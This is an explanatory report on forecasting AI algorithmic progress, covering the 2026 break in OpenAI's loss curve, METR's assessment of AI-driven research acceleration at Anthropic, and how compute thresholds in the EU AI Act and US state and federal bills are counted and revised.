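The most direct explanation is that OpenAI's algorithms and data began to improve faster. Another is that OpenAI started using much more compute for each training run. These explanations overlap, because better algorithms can make larger runs possible. Patel and Han (2026), who retrained old and new recipes in the September experiment, argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that this was the main value of better model designs. Large runs can fail because training becomes unstable or memory runs out. Once researchers solve such a problem, the improvement may show up as a jump in compute.

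AI systems may also have sped up the research. Patel and Han mention Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results. If so, improving training data, which mattered most to pretraining progress in Patel and Han's experiment, could be among the easier parts of the research to automate. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of discoveries in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them, according to Lorica.

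In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then have used its accumulated computing capacity for a few larger runs in quick succession. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, and five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, so there was enough time. gw doesn't claim to be certain but calls this the hypothesis to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

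The backlog explanation fits the evidence best so far, because it accounts for both the flat years and the sudden fall. It also fits the loss curve Anthropic published in December. Techkoll reports that METR saw Anthropic's loss fall faster in 2026 too, but that the change was less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies used different text, so the comparison is only suggestive. AI could also have helped OpenAI clear its backlog.

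OpenAI could answer part of the question by publishing the training compute of each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger runs would explain the break. If they lay below it, the recipe must have improved. Training small models with both recipes at several compute budgets would give a cleaner answer, because it would also show whether the gain grows with scale.

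Neither would show whether people or AI systems found the improvements, or when. Outsiders would need to know when researchers first tested each important change and how much of the work AI did. If most of the changes dated from 2024 and 2025, gw would be largely right. Later models will also provide some evidence, because a company can use up a backlog only once, so the fall in loss should then slow unless new ideas are also arriving faster.

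### Breaks in capability indices

Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break in early 2026, although one might expect scores to rise faster if pretraining sped up so much. In a December 5 research note, three METR researchers suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they generate while working on a problem. Progress in this skill can raise scores even when loss hardly changes, so the indices could have kept climbing at a steady rate while OpenAI's gains shifted from this skill to pretraining. METR's research notes get less review than its full reports.

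Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier break in the ECI to April 2024, when the best score began to grow 90% faster. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

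Companies sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, breaks the ECI trend down by developer. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and for a while its models were the frontier. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025, and it then caught up. Each company sped up once, so the frontier did not become four times as fast. nostalgebraist suggests that the second break may simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. The data for individual companies are sparse, but the cause matters for forecasting because a method that spreads between companies gives each a single boost, while AI that speeds up research could keep speeding it up.

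Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to early data only, used it to predict the following six months, then repeated the test, moving forward one observation at a time. Three of the measures had clearly sped up: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast.

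The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, had not sped up. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate. Those curves can give very different forecasts for the next five years.

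Even with public scores, a break takes time to confirm. Ivanov gives Epoch AI's trend for the best models as 16.6 points a year. If that is 90% faster than before, the old rate was about 8.7 points a year. Six months after the break, the index would be about four points above the old trend, but Epoch AI's interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is almost seven points wide. The analysis that dated the break to April 2024 includes Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025, so it was completed at least 19 months after the break.

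### AI research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR had much better access when it examined whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use.

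METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

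METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If so, the other sources of progress must have sped up by more than the index did. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, so effective compute grows 24-fold. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its speed requires effective compute to grow 24 × 24, or 576-fold, a year. With training compute still growing fourfold, the other sources would have to contribute 144-fold a year. If the index rose only 1.4 times as fast as before, they would have to contribute about 21-fold. These figures take the index's scale literally, which is risky because models now score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, but they show how much an uncertain speed-up widens the range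 for algorithmic progress.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. The evidence for this share is weaker than for the acceleration itself. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the public data and found that they were also fitted well by a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Hiring could also have contributed, as two of the 11 researchers METR quotes named it among the most important factors.

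Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about its own work a month earlier. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

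Both reports could be right, since the companies may use AI differently and they measured different things. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Either the situation changed within weeks or the two statements use different standards, and outsiders don't have the data to tell which.

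This makes automated research a particular problem for forecasters. Past rates of algorithmic progress mostly reflect work by people, whose numbers grow gradually. If AI does a rising share of the work, progress could accelerate well beyond any past rate. It could also slow if experiments run short of compute or good training data runs out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

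### Algorithms as trade secrets

The public can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which outside studies try to infer. The published version also redacts one Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation for the acceleration, revealing only that it is a factor other than AI.

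Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI faced the same concern when it published its loss figures. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Developers have a strong incentive to keep algorithms secret because a rival can copy a good idea with little effort. Chip makers risk less by publishing a chip's speed, because competitors still can't easily build the same chip.

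Secrecy can also hide how close a company is to a limit it has set for itself. In a public document in August, Anthropic stated that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

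The delay matters even when it lasts only months. Projecting OpenAI's old loss trend from February to November 2026 would have underestimated effective compute by a factor of between 2 and 17, depending on which row of the earlier table is most accurate. By comparison, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2.4 for transistor costs after ten years.

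## How far apart the forecasts are after five years

A quantity with a doubling time of d months grows by a factor of 2^(60/d) over five years. The table applies this to the published intervals for chips and algorithms. All are 95% intervals except the one in the second row, which is 90%.

| Trend | Doubling time in months | Slow end | Central | Fast end | Fast end ÷ slow end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
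| GPU price-performance, 2006–2021 | 29.5 (26.9–32.6) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 21 (16–27) | 4.7 | 7.3 | 13 | 2.7 |
| Image-recognition algorithms | 9 (4–25) | 5 | 100 | 33,000 | 6,200 |
| Language-model algorithms, preferred equation | 8 (5–14) | 20 | 180 | 4,100 | 210 |
| Language-model algorithms, equations pooled | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 11 | 210 | 1.1 trillion | 100 billion |

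The two chip estimates are from Epoch AI, the image-recognition estimate is from Erdil and Besiroglu, and the last two rows use the preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The pooled equations fit the historical data too loosely to exclude a trillionfold gain, though nobody expects one.

Part of the gap comes from faster progress, because the same percentage error in a doubling time matters more when there are more doublings. But most of it comes from poorer measurement. If the language-model doubling time were known to within about 10%, as the GPU one is, the five-year range would be 110-fold to 300-fold, and the ratio between the ends would be 2.7 instead of 210. Rounding also matters, since the unrounded fast end of the language-model interval is 4.5 months, which gives 10,300-fold growth instead of 4,100-fold.

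The choice of method also changes the five-year forecast more for algorithms than for chips. The lowest and highest central estimates for chips, 26% and 49% a year, give about threefold and sevenfold growth over five years. For language models, a threefold yearly gain gives about 240-fold growth, while the sixfold yearly gain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives about 7,800-fold.

### Trend error and forecast error

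These intervals reflect only uncertainty about the average past rate. The rate could also change, so the table understates the uncertainty in forecasts for both chips and algorithms.

For chips, Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula gives a rough idea of how much yearly shocks widen the forecast range. They estimate the size of these shocks as K = 0.02 + 0.76 × r, where r is the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. GPU price-performance improved at a rate of 0.28, so K would be about 0.23. With 15 years of data, the 95% range for growth over the next five years is then about 1.1-fold to 15-fold, far wider than the range of 3.6 to 4.7 without shocks. The ratio between its ends is 13, still much smaller than the ratio of 210 for language models, which doesn't yet include any shocks.

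Nobody has a long enough yearly series to estimate K for AI algorithms. An eight-month doubling time corresponds to a rate of 1.04, for which the fitted line gives a K of about 0.8. The only technology in Farmer and Lafond's data that improved nearly as fast was DNA sequencing, with a rate of 0.84 and a K of 0.83. If algorithms are that noisy, shocks alone would typically make a five-year forecast off by a factor of six, even if we knew the past rate exactly. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.7 for GPUs. The comparison is rough because algorithms may not behave like manufactured goods.

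A steady trend can be badly measured, so a wide interval for the past rate of algorithmic progress doesn't mean that progress was irregular. Better experiments would narrow that interval, and AI companies may already know their own rates quite well. But they would still face shocks, such as the sudden change in OpenAI's loss curve in 2026.

The historical data also make changes in the rate of progress hard to detect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* includes a test for a single change, which compares doubling times before and after a cutoff year, using each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. Progress was somewhat faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they warn that the test could easily miss a smaller one.

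### No agreed unit

A long series is useful for forecasting only if it measures the same thing throughout. Farmer and Lafond call this the problem of invariant units. Electricity meets this condition because a kilowatt-hour has stayed the same for a century, but televisions don't, since a new set does much more than an old one. FLOP per dollar is closer to electricity, although number formats complicate it.

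Algorithms have no such unit. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) gives the example of a chess program whose speed doubles steadily. The number of positions it examines grows exponentially, its rating grows linearly, and the number of moves it looks ahead grows more slowly still. Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down can therefore depend on the measure.

Algorithms outside AI also tend to improve more on larger problems. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. The median family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. One family, which finds the nearest match to a given item, improved in total by a factor of 15 for a hundred items and about 4 million for a hundred million items.

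Researchers have measured algorithmic progress in language models by loss on old texts, by benchmark scores and by capability indices, and the gain can depend on the size of the training run. A five-year forecast of this progress is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a task and a scale.

### Few large advances

Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth improvement of hardware with the "large, but infrequent improvements" of algorithms. They took their algorithm families from 57 textbooks and counted an improvement only when it reduced how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with input size. On average, a family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. If those were spread evenly over 50 years, about one family in seven would improve in a given five-year period.

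Individual families also differed widely from the average. Just under half barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. For optimal binary search trees, a way of arranging data for quick lookup, methods published in two 1971 papers reduced the computation needed from exponential in the size of the input to almost proportional to it. As of 2021, no later exact method had done better. A forecaster who fitted a trend in 1970 would have missed this advance, and refitting it in 1972 would have led them to predict further gains that never came.

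Progress in AI training is probably less uneven than this, because training combines many components and small gains in different places partly average out, as they do in a new generation of chips. But single advances still matter a great deal. Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of 3.3-fold to 46-fold for the gain from the transformer alone. A forecaster would have to predict both when the next such advance will arrive and how large it will be.

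### Research effort and experimental compute

Even a smooth historical trend may depend on inputs that won't keep growing at the same rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* describes this with an idea-production equation, which economists use to relate research effort to progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute, the FLOP that researchers use to test ideas. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Both are positive. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

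growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If E stopped growing, A would keep rising and the growth rate would gradually fall towards zero. For the growth rate to stay constant, E^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast, which gives

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

Steady algorithmic progress therefore requires steady growth in experimental compute. If compute keeps growing at its current pace, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker expect the rate of algorithmic progress to settle near this value within months.

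The effect on a five-year forecast can be large. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, their own estimate, while experimental compute grows fivefold, the rate Epoch AI gives for the training compute of leading language models. Over five years, algorithms would improve about 525-fold. If compute growth slowed to 2.2-fold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the gain would be only 23-fold. A forecast of algorithms thus depends on forecasts of spending and chip prices, which do change. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

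Whitfill, Snodin and Becker apply the equation to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They predict that AI will complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, whereas extending the past trend gives 2029. At 80% reliability, their forecast is seven years later than the trend's.

These dates rely on a strong assumption, that compute is the only input limiting research. An alternative version of the equation adds labour, L:

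growth rate of A = (λ / β) × [(1 − α) × growth rate of E + α × growth rate of L]

The share α measures how much labour, L, matters. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, L could grow much faster than any company can hire, and algorithmic progress could speed up even while growth in compute slowed. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes the compute-only version harder to defend.

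The evidence for the equation is also indirect. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which fits the theory but also many others. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested one of the theory's implications on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, and found that time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both. This supports their assumption about training but doesn't show how much experimental compute contributes to new algorithms.

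Chip progress depends on research spending too. But chip makers commit to designs and factories years ahead, so a slowdown in their research would take longer to reach buyers, and outsiders would have more warning.

### Steady algorithms and unsteady chips

The best evidence against the view that algorithmic progress is hard to forecast is Grace's survey of progress in Boolean satisfiability (a standard logic problem), game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace concluded that improvements tend to be incremental and form "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Chess programs gained around 50 rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs improved by about one rank a year for three decades.

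These records are less regular than they look. Grace estimates that faster hardware contributed about half of the gains in chess and Go. Chess progress had been smooth since the 1960s, but in one comparison on equal hardware, almost all the progress after 2006 came in a single jump. The time needed to solve the logic problems fell by 13% a year between the 2007 and 2009 competitions and by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011. Grace also warns that progress may have been unusually fast in fields with well-known benchmarks.

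Still, Grace's survey is a useful counterweight to Sherry and Thompson, who studied worst-case guarantees. Those improve only when someone finds a fundamentally better method. Grace mostly studied practical performance, which tinkering can also improve, and training an AI model is more like Grace's examples in that respect. It is reasonable to expect algorithmic progress in AI to continue in most years, but its rate is much harder to predict.

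Anyone who extended machine learning's long-run trend in 2013 would have missed deep learning, although the first sign of it was already in the data. Grace's survey that year found "steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy across much of the field, though progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. The survey quotes an email about AlexNet's 2012 victory in which the computer scientist Yann LeCun describes vision researchers as stunned that it reached 15% error when everyone else was at 25%. AI Impacts, a research group that hosts a summary of the survey, later added a note that machine learning had seen more progress by 2017.

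Hardware trends have also broken. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy, as quoted by Epoch AI, puts the doubling time of chip price-performance at one to two years until the mid-2000s and at three to four years from about 2008 to 2018. Using the middle of each range, a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have predicted about tenfold growth over five years, nearly four times the actual 2.7-fold. In 2026 chip rents rose instead of falling, and by October a training run on H100s cost more than twice what the 49% trend would have predicted a year earlier.

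Hardware forecasts are therefore less reliable than the roughly 30% error in the first row of the table suggests. But a factor of four is a large error for a chip forecast, while the ends of the language-model interval are already nine and 23 times away from its centre.

### Forecasts that can be checked

Few people have published forecasts of both algorithmic progress and hardware that are old enough to check. Cotra's is the best known. According to the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, its premises were impressively accurate, but its conclusion was twenty years too late.

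Cotra assumed that hardware price-performance would double every 2.5 years. That implies 2.1-fold growth from early 2023 to late 2025, when Epoch AI's average for the chips actually sold rose about 2.5-fold. For algorithms, Cotra assumed that the compute required would halve every two to three years, a three- to sixfold gain over five years. The later estimate of an eight-month halving time gives a 180-fold gain, 30 to 60 times Cotra's figure. Even the slow end of that estimate's range, 14 months, gives three to six times Cotra's figure. The comparison is imperfect because Cotra was forecasting the compute needed for a transformative AI system, while the later estimates are based on how well models predict text. Still, it suggests that Cotra's forecast was much further off for algorithms than for chips.

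The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about both compute prices and algorithmic efficiency. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares its results with Cotra's assumptions. The superforecasters, who had strong records on earlier questions, gave answers that implied compute prices would halve about every four years. Over five years, that differs from Cotra's assumption by less than a factor of two. Their answers on the efficiency of image-recognition training implied a 3-fold to 10-fold gain in five years. Epoch AI staff, polled for a 2023 forecasting model, gave a range equivalent to 56-fold to 5,600-fold, which doesn't overlap with the superforecasters' range.

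Epoch AI then revised its range twice within three months. It first replaced the poll with a range based on Erdil and Besiroglu's study, equivalent to 11-fold to 1,800-fold in five years, and then raised that range to 17-fold to 7,500-fold.

Some of the tournament's forecasts for the end of 2024 should now be easy to check. Those about chips can be compared with price lists and datasheets. Forecasters also had to predict how much training efficiency would improve over AlexNet, but by the end of 2024 OpenAI had not updated its public record of that improvement for more than four years.

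## What the laws count, and how their numbers can be changed

A law that sets a compute threshold also has to specify which computation counts towards it and who can change it later. Because algorithmic progress is hard to forecast, the procedure for changing the number may matter as much as the number itself. The main thresholds in force in December 2026 are the European Union's, at 10^25 FLOP, and California's, at 10^26 FLOP.

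### A first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute should determine which models regulators examine, but should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. Under their scheme, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must tell the regulator about it and thoroughly investigate what it can do, for example by testing whether it helps people hack into computers. The results then show which safeguards are appropriate. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, as long as the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

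Their reason is that compute is a crude guide to what a model can do and an even cruder one to the harm it might cause. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas testing requires a trained model and counting users requires a release. A compute threshold is also fairly hard to game, because a developer that uses less compute to stay below it usually gets a weaker model.

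This last argument assumes that the algorithms stay the same. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as gradual progress across the field rather than a way to evade the law, so they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken slowly. The sudden change in OpenAI's loss curve in 2026 is a reason to doubt that the link will weaken slowly, unless larger training runs caused the change.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that Heim co-wrote, also treats a threshold as a filter and adds that there needs to be a mechanism for updating it. The article points out that even without a formal threshold, a judge might treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen a harm.

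### Why 10^25 and 10^26

Neither number marks a known level of danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Other abilities appeared at different amounts of compute. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Either way, there is no obvious amount of compute at which models in general become dangerous.

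Lawmakers instead set their thresholds close to the training compute of the best models of the time. When EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, the Commission explained that this would cover the most advanced models then available, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26, which was above the estimated training compute of every model released by then, so it was aimed at the next generation. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, a rate at which the tenfold gap between the two thresholds represents only about 20 months of growth.

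Cost was another consideration, since a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. Some lawmakers also wrote cost into the definition. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training costs.

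Heim and Koessler don't claim that either figure is right. They write that the risk from models at any given amount of compute is highly uncertain, so a low threshold may cover many harmless models and a high one may miss dangerous ones.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that they do if the model's cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

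The provider counts the compute itself, and has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that one will. It then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The provider has to supply the evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The EU's line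 works much as Heim and Koessler recommend, because exceptions are possible in both directions.

The EU's count is also the broadest. Recital 111 includes the compute for everything a developer does before deployment to improve a model's capabilities, and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Reinforcement learning fits that description too.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. Counting the compute used to generate it can put a model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a 400-billion-parameter model generated 5 trillion of those tokens, that took another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at two FLOP per parameter per token. The total is about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

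The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which also contain the 30% accuracy rule, add two numbers. The first is 10^23 FLOP, above which a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. This classification brings lighter duties, such as documentation.

The second, one third, applies when a company modifies someone else's model. The company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out how much compute trained it, the company uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

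Because the rule is relative, it is lenient towards changes to very large models. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company could use 1.5 × 10^25 to modify it without normally becoming a provider, even though that is more than the threshold for a whole model. SB 1047 instead set a fixed limit, and would have treated a covered model as a new one if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

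The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and don't bind the courts, but the Commission can revise them without changing the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would mainly delay the rules on high-risk uses of AI and would not change the 10^25 threshold.

### From the executive order to state laws

Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Both numbers were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce could replace them without going to Congress. President Trump revoked the order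 in January 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept the 10^26 figure. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than that many integer or floating-point operations. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the EU's rules, the definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

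SB 53 adds a revenue test for its heavier duties. Only large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Smaller companies above the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious incidents.

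Lawmakers narrowed the bill before it passed. They raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and removed a provision that would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Under the final law, California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommends changes, which only the legislature can make.

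New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes both as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. New York's RAISE Act differed more from SB 53 when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Without that clause, a capable distilled model could stay well below the thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and added the same $500 million revenue test.

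According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers, while SB 1047 would also have covered companies that rent out computing power. Heim and Koessler suggest that the compute provider could in principle confirm a developer's count, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require it to.

### The bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives in July. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's basic definition of a frontier developer included a revenue test, unlike the basic definition in the state laws. The July bill dropped this test, so it counts any entity that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

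A developer's revenue and spending determine which further duties apply. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both measured over three years. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Every frontier developer has to publish a report on each new model it deploys. Large ones also need a risk framework and a yearly audit, and very large ones have to hire a licensed outside organisation to check whether their safeguards are adequate. A company's size indicates whether it can afford this work, though it is no better a measure of a model's danger than compute is.

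The bill's counting rule resembles California's, and neither mentions synthetic data, but the bill's is more loosely drafted. It counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other "substantial modification". Elsewhere, the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters, which takes no training compute.

It is also unclear whether a small company becomes a frontier developer when it fine-tunes a large model whose parameters are public. The definition of a frontier model counts the compute used in both the original run and the fine-tuning, so the result would be a frontier model. But someone else did nearly all of that computation, so the company may not have "trained" the model with the compute required to be a frontier developer. If it is one, the spending tests would exempt it from the heavier duties, but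 it would still have to publish reports.

The July bill is still pending and was referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. One major change is that the revised version doesn't override stronger state laws, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*, so state thresholds could remain in force alongside a federal one.

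Two newer proposals would give the government more power over the models they cover. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Its November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the subject as "frontier artificial intelligence" and gives no compute figure. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Hashim and colleagues describe the act as a licensing system in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

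The definition matters more in a licensing bill like this one, which could delay a harmless model by months if it falls above the threshold. SB 53 would require only some paperwork from the developer. A licensing law could still use compute as a first filter if compute determined only who has to apply and the decision depended on test results.

Some American proposals use 10^26, but a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 sets its threshold at 10^25, according to the investor David Sacks, whose objections appear in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

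The table compares the EU's rules with the main American texts that give a number:

| | Threshold | What counts | Who counts | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation | Provider, which notifies the Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models | Compute used to train the model, with no detailed rule | Developer, which reported to the government | The Secretary of Commerce |
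| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Developer | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | 10^26 operations; revenue and spending tests for the heavier duties | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other substantial modifications | Developer | An official in the Commerce Department, upwards only; otherwise Congress |

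### Whether to count post-training

The EU's rules, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all count compute beyond pretraining, which Heim and Koessler advised against for three reasons. Scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, so there was no evidence for a threshold based on the combined total. Fine-tuning also used too little compute to matter, usually about 1% of pretraining compute and at most about 14% for the large models they knew of. And many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes it impractical to keep recounting its compute.

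The second reason was sound in 2024 but is weaker now. Developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did then, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of o3's lead over GPT-4o. A count limited to pretraining could miss a growing share of what makes a model capable.

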